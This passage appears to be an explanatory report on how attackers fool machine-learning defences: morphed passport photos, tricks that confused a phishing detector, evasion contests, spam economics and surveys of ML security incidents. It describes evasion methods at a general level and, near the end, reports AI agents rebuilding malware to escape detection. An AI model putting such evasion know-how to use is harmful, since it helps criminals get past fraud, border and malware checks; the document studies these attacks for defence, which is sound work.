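The Polish guard may have been unusual. In an experiment published in 2016, Ferrara and others asked 44 border guards and 543 members of the public to compare morphs with photos of the people blended into them. The guards accepted about 75% of the morphs and the public about 58%. The guards also accepted slightly more of the genuine pairs, 92% against 88%, so they may have accepted more morphs partly because they were more inclined to accept any pair.

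According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde found that untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of even blends as pictures of the fraudster, and that explaining morphs to them improved this by only 10%. People recognise friends in very different photos but are bad at matching a stranger to a picture, and nearly everyone a border guard checks is a stranger.

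A larger study by the European research project iMARS tested border guards, document examiners and other specialists. In one part, 469 people judged pairs of photos, and in another, 410 judged single photos. Their accuracy varied widely and seemed to improve with practice, but those who took longer did no better.

Real border checks may be harder than these tests. Una Kelly, a participant at the NIST conference, suggested that examiners would probably do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the photos were morphs. Robertson recommends choosing staff for their natural ability. About 2% of people are "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, and Busch reports that they are also better at detecting morphs.

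### How many morphs are in use?

Nobody knows how many passports carry morphed photos, and the counts of discovered cases are hard to reconcile. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that over 1,000 have been found in Europe, but gives no source. It also quotes Busch as saying that people in Mali buy passports that have morphed photos and belong to European citizens of similar age and skin colour.

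iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries and got a much smaller number. About half had never found a morph, and the others had found between one and five each, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. That adds up to about 50 at most. The Slovenian police alone had reported more than 40, so the survey evidently missed some of the main discoveries. Some of the agencies had recorded more than a hundred cases of other kinds of photo manipulation.

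Even a complete count of confirmed discoveries would give only a minimum for the number of travellers who use morphs. When a morph works, the border's records show that the passport's owner crossed, and nobody has a reason to investigate. Forty discoveries would mean about 80 such travellers if staff catch half of them, but about 2,000 if staff catch one in fifty. Estimating the total requires knowing the share caught, which nobody has measured at a real border.

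The discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical. Staff are more likely to notice a bad blend than a good one, and a criminal group that sends several customers on the same flight is easier to trace than two friends who share a passport once.

Some later reports are less certain. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes suspicious photos sent to Australia's Department of Home Affairs through an app for electronic visas. In several applications, somebody seemed to have merged the middle of each traveller's face into a picture of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince thought the purpose was probably to meet the app's picture-quality requirements while still matching the traveller's passport. The department suspected that travel agents were responsible for most breaches of its rule that applicants be photographed live, but it could not confirm that the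 pictures were morphs. Because the applications were for visas, they don't belong in a count of passports.

### Software that detects morphs

Some detectors examine only the suspect photo, so a passport office can use them on an application that arrives with a single photo. Blending can leave odd skin texture or unnatural areas around the eyes, nostrils and lips. Every camera also adds its own pattern of faint noise, so a morph may contain a mixture of two patterns.

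Other detection methods compare the suspect photo with a known genuine one, such as the picture a border gate has just taken. These methods usually build on face recognition and look for differences in identity instead of traces of editing. They depend less on which program made the morph, but they need the second photo.

NIST has tested both kinds since 2018. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, reported that single-photo detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. The one exception was a detector from Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with Bologna's own methods. In August 2025 NIST published better results, and Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* gives a figure from May 2026:

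| Detector | Genuine photos wrongly flagged | Morphs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single photo, most detectors, 2020 | 1% | Under 12% |
| Single photo, best cases, familiar morphing software, 2025 | 1% | Up to 100% |
| Single photo, unfamiliar morphing software, 2025 | Not given | Can fall well below 40% |
| Two photos, best cases, 2025 | Not given | 72% to 90% |
| Two photos, one leading detector, 2026 | 1% | About 72% |

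The gap between familiar and unfamiliar software matters because criminals can choose a program that the detector's developers haven't seen. Newer AI methods also leave fewer traces. Detectors also struggle with photos that have been printed and scanned, which are common because many passport offices routinely scan the paper photos that applicants post to them. In the 2020 tests, most detectors flagged nearly all scanned photos as morphs, including the genuine ones.

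A false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a border, where nearly all travellers are honest. If 1 in 10,000 travellers used a morph, only about 1 in 140 of the leading detector's alarms would be real. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter rate of 0.3%, which would still mean about 3,000 false alarms per million travellers.

A passport office has more time to check each photograph than a border gate does. If it receives 2,000 applications a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces 20 false alarms, which a small team could examine. Ngan and Grother suggest setting the threshold according to how many alarms the staff can review.

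Staff can also compare the new photo with the applicant's earlier ones. In the example, an honest applicant's new photo might score 0.87 against an old one, while a morph might score 0.70. A score that is low for the same person but high for two strangers is a reason to look more closely, though ageing, surgery or a poor picture can also cause it. Staff can then look for a scar or mole that appears in only one of the photos, or search the agency's database for a second person who resembles the new picture.

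### Taking the photograph at the passport office

A morph can get into a passport only if the applicant controls the photograph. Ngan and Grother say that keeping morphs out of passport applications is one of the most effective defences. The simplest way to do this is to have a trained official take the picture. Applicants may then have to travel a long way, so a country can also authorise local photographers to send pictures directly to the passport office.

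Germany banned morphed photos in about 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Scientists publish datasets and tools for detecting face morphed identity documents*, but a ban does little if officials can't recognise a morph. From May 2025, German authorities were to accept only biometric photographs for passports, identity cards and immigration documents, Biometric Update reported. Germany has also installed kiosks in municipal offices to collect applicants' faces and fingerprints. The kiosks check for presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. Without that check, an applicant could hold a tablet showing a morph in front of the camera.

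The change doesn't affect existing passports. Many countries issue passports for ten years, so a morph accepted just before the change could remain in use for a decade. Border agencies also have to accept passports from countries that still let applicants supply their own photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves, which would reduce false alarms and leave more time to check other passports.

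Even perfect control over passport photographs doesn't stop a traveller from borrowing the passport of someone who looks like them. The Slovenian group was already searching for lookalikes to make its morphs more convincing, but two people who look enough alike can share a passport without a morph.

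## Why do real attackers use such simple methods?

Many of the real deceptions were simple. Borrowing a lookalike's passport requires no software, and many others took little more than a misspelled word, a piece of tape or a still photograph. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals seldom use the more elaborate methods that researchers have spent much of their time on.

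The gradient in that title is a list of numbers showing how much a detector's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose the input is a picture with 50,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the score moves by 0.02 per unit of brightness, up for some pixels and down for others. Changing one pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by at most 0.0002. If the effects add up, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction lowers the score by 10, and a person would probably see no difference. An attacker needs the model itself to calculate the gradient exactly. Without it, the attacker has to build an imitation of the model or estimate the gradient by sending many test inputs.

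Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning models that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks and 63% tested on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and one in five experimented on a real system.

### What confused a phishing detector

The researchers studied phishing pages, which imitate a company's website, to find out what criminals do. A security company's commercial detector examined pictures of these pages, for example by identifying logos and looking for login forms. When its score was uncertain, a human analyst checked the page.

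In July 2022 there were 9,174 uncertain results for pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through these for pages that somebody might have designed to confuse the detector, and stopped when they had 100, after about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded differed from the detector's training data in other ways, such as showing a company's new logo. The 100 pages contained these tricks:

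| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. None of the tricks requires computing a gradient. Blurring and stretching mainly interfere with software that reads text in pictures, as the specks in image spam did in 2006.

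Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim to be certain how attackers made their images. A blurred logo can look the same whether a criminal guessed that blurring would help or a program calculated how much blur to add. They wrote that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker.

The sample of 9,174 pages would also miss any page that the detector confidently classified as harmless because of an optimised picture, since no analyst would have checked it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that optimised tricks are rare.

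The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. But a journalist writing about a man who wore wigs to fool a face check would probably use neither term, so the search could easily have missed real attacks.

### Four layers at Facebook

Even a perfect method of fooling one model may achieve little if the model is only part of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers that a spammer has to get past on Facebook:

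| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is acting instead of a person |
| Access | Whether the account is fake or stolen |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves unlike a normal user's, for instance by posting very fast |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules |

Research papers usually attack the kind of content model found in the last layer. Suppose there are four layers, and each stops 80% of the spam that reaches it. Of 10,000 spam posts, 2,000 get past the first layer, 400 past the second, 80 past the third and 16 past the fourth. A spammer who could always fool the content model would get all 80 through, five times as many as before but still under 1% of the total. The spammer would gain just as much by defeating any other layer, perhaps by buying accounts that look genuine.

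A blocked spammer also can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait and see. Two identical posts can get different responses, which makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

Bursztein recommends the same approach based on Google's experience. A service should give as little feedback as possible, delay it, and limit how many messages each account or internet address can test. He adds that these limits have helped create a black market in accounts and addresses.

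Several layers don't guarantee a strong defence. The phishing detector also combined several models, and blurred logos still caused errors. Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how much spam each of Facebook's layers stops, so the 80% in the example is only an illustration.

### How much work is an attack?

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, the test inputs an attacker sends to the detector. Lowd and Meek, for example, counted the test emails a spammer would need. A 2021 contest showed how misleading this measure can be.

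Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not its code. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
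| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

By this measure, the winning attack was 31 times as efficient as the one in fourth place. But the fourth team had apparently automated its queries, so they probably took little human effort. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The winners were two scientists from Kaspersky, who relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and finished on the last day.

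The winners considered an automated method that uses many queries, but rejected it because they would have lost the contest with it. A public leaderboard also showed the later teams what score they had to beat. A criminal gets no prize for using few queries, so the automated method might have been a better choice for a criminal if the detector allowed that many.

Days are not a reliable measure of effort either. The winners said they started work after seeing a rival's score of 343. The rival didn't reach that score until day 41, but the winners had made their first submission on day 31. The organisers' records don't include the hours anyone worked.

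A similar contest in 2020 used malware. The best defence stopped 77% of the altered programs that contestants submitted, but the winning team got all 50 of its malicious programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. The team described its techniques as simple.

### What is a delivered message worth?

Whether a better attack is worth the effort depends on how much more it earns. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this for spam by secretly joining Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent advertisements for an online pharmacy. Storm's controllers passed their instructions through intermediate computers. The researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in the instructions so the spam led to their own harmless copy of the pharmacy's website.

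Over 26 days in March and April 2008, they recorded the following:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipients' mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Delivered to an inbox | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

About three quarters of the messages failed before the recipient's mail server accepted them, for reasons such as invalid addresses and blacklisted senders. Disguising the word "Viagra" better would not have helped deliver a message sent to an invalid address.

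The site showed an error message at checkout, so nobody paid. If all 28 customers had completed their orders, they would have spent $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. The going rate for sending spam was reportedly just under $80 per million, ten times as much. The spammers would also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the campaign themselves, because anyone paying that rate would have lost money. They estimated that they had observed about 1.5% of the network, and that the whole campaign brought in about $9,500 per active day.

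The revenue is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{revenue}=\text{messages sent}\times\text{share delivered}\times\text{sales per delivered message}\times\text{price}$$

If the other three stay the same, doubling the share delivered doubles the revenue, however small that share is. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 68 of every million pharmacy messages into the inbox. If a new trick had got another 68 through, Gmail would still have stopped 99.986% of the messages, but the spammers' revenue from Gmail users would have doubled.

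This gives spammers a strong reason to keep trying new tricks, but not necessarily expensive ones. Suppose the campaign's owners keep half the revenue, or $4,750 a day, and trying a new spelling costs them $50 in labour. One in ten spellings works, increasing deliveries by 20% for two days until the filters start blocking it. Each success costs $500 and earns an extra 0.2 × $4,750 × 2 = $1,900, a profit of $1,400.

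Now suppose an optimised attack costs $20,000 to develop and doubles deliveries, but also lasts only two days. It would earn an extra $9,500, leaving a net loss of $10,500. It would have to work for more than four days to pay for itself.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, doubted that such attacks would last that long. In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them on a large scale. He thought the optimisation took little effort, and that the hard part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to detect. Sophos sells such defences, and Berlin offered no test results.

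Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their sales rates to other campaigns. They recorded only 28 sales, and chance could easily have made that 20 or 36. Spam also earns unusually little per attempt. A thief who tested malware at Scan4You later cost one retailer about $292 million. Someone expecting a theft of that size could afford to spend $20,000 on a method that worked once. The economics therefore explain simple methods in bulk fraud much better than in attacks on a single valuable target.

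### Should defenders wait for an attack to appear?

Biggio and Roli argue that designers should anticipate attacks instead of waiting for them. In reactive security, a designer studies each new attack and then builds a defence against it, as spam filter designers did with image spam. This does not protect the victims of the first attack. In proactive security, the designer works out how someone might attack the system, simulates those attacks, adds defences where necessary, and repeats the process before releasing the system.

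They also point out that unskilled criminals can use a sophisticated attack if somebody else has automated it. For example, phishing kits automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide phishing pages there. In the spam example, a developer could spend $20,000 on the optimised attack and sell it to 100 spammers for a little over $200 each. The attack might then stop working sooner, since 100 spammers would give defenders more examples to learn from, but each buyer would need only a few hours of extra deliveries to recover the price.

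Whether attackers already optimise depends partly on what counts as optimising. Bursztein writes that they actively do, citing services that test malware against antivirus products. A criminal who keeps altering a program until no scanner detects it is searching for the best version by trial and error, without calculating a gradient.

Attackers can also use knowledge of a particular product instead of mathematics. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only one of several similar parts of a message. The spammer filled a hidden part with the names of reputable websites.

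In a discussion with Berlin, Biggio argued that searching through combinations of changes could reveal blind spots even in a complex product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two men were talking about different attackers. Berlin meant someone attacking on a large scale, who gives defenders plenty of examples, while many research papers are about someone trying to stay unnoticed.

The two positions overlap. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that defenders should simulate attacks, but want them to consider how likely each attack is and what it would cost the attacker and the defender. Biggio and Roli's procedure already lets a designer decide that a defence is unnecessary. The remaining disagreement is about how much to spend defending against an attack that nobody has seen criminals use.

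### What surveys and case collections miss

Optimised attacks may be under-represented in the record if victims notice them less often than simple ones. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks of each kind. Victims notice half of the simple attacks but only a tenth of the optimised ones, and they make public a tenth of the attacks they notice. The record will contain five simple attacks and one optimised attack.

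Surveys can reach victims who have never gone public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who worked with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems, but their descriptions reduced the number considerably:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
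| A data breach | 6 |
| Another kind of security problem | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

Two of the five cases involved mistakes by self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In another case, workers labelling training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work, a form of poisoning that required no mathematics.

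None of the five clearly involved a spam filter, intrusion detector, antivirus scanner or biometric check. But in answer to another question, one respondent described users who posted different comments to learn what triggered a spam and abuse filter, then told others how to get around it.

The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers had contacted many of them directly. Fewer than a third said they knew about attacks on machine learning. The rest may not have recognised an attack, so the survey could have missed some. It could also have overstated the share of people affected if those who had experienced an attack were more willing to answer.

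In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could see or change their data and query their models. Research papers often assumed that an attacker could change more of the training data, or send more queries, than these organisations would allow. But for each of the six kinds of attack in the study, including evasion and poisoning, some organisations did give outsiders the necessary access. Since some attacks need few queries or little data, the researchers concluded that defences were still necessary. The survey did not measure how often anyone used this access to attack.

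Collections of cases depend on what people submit. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Such a collection will tend to include attacks that make a good story or that researchers staged, and to miss fraud that a bank dealt with privately. The US research organisation MITRE keeps another collection, ATLAS, specifically for attacks on AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues cite ATLAS as evidence that the few recorded attackers mostly relied on guesswork.

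Better reporting would help, but *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents. Without them, two organisations may describe the same kind of attack differently, or one may not report it at all.

### Has AI made sophisticated attacks cheap?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) said that attackers still overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and that attacks optimised against a particular model were not yet in large-scale use. It nevertheless recommended preparing for those attacks, because they could do a great deal of damage, especially to AI systems that act on their own. Biggio, a leading advocate of preparing early, co-wrote the paper, which describes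 real attackers in much the same way as Apruzzese and colleagues did.

The description may already be out of date, because Pustozerova and colleagues support it with studies from 2023 and 2024, before attackers had AI agents as capable as those of 2026. Since those studies, Anthropic has reported agents that rebuilt malware to escape detection, and Sophos has found a laboratory where agents did similar work.

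These agents worked more like the fourth-placed team in the phishing contest than like the attackers in most research papers, and neither company reported that the agents calculated gradients. AI's first effect seems to have been to make trial and error easier. Fraudsters also use deepfakes, which depend on advanced AI, but they can use software that somebody else has built and don't have to optimise the fake against a particular bank's detector.

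Cheaper development could still make optimised attacks worthwhile. If AI agents cut the cost in the spam example from $20,000 to $1,000, the attack would make a profit of $8,500, about six times as much as a successful misspelling. But if defenders used AI to block the attack after two hours instead of two days, it would bring in only about $400 and lose money again.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these costs have changed for real attackers. The attackers' tools would be the best evidence of which methods they use. An altered picture doesn't show how the attacker chose the alterations, but the records of a laboratory like the one Sophos found may.
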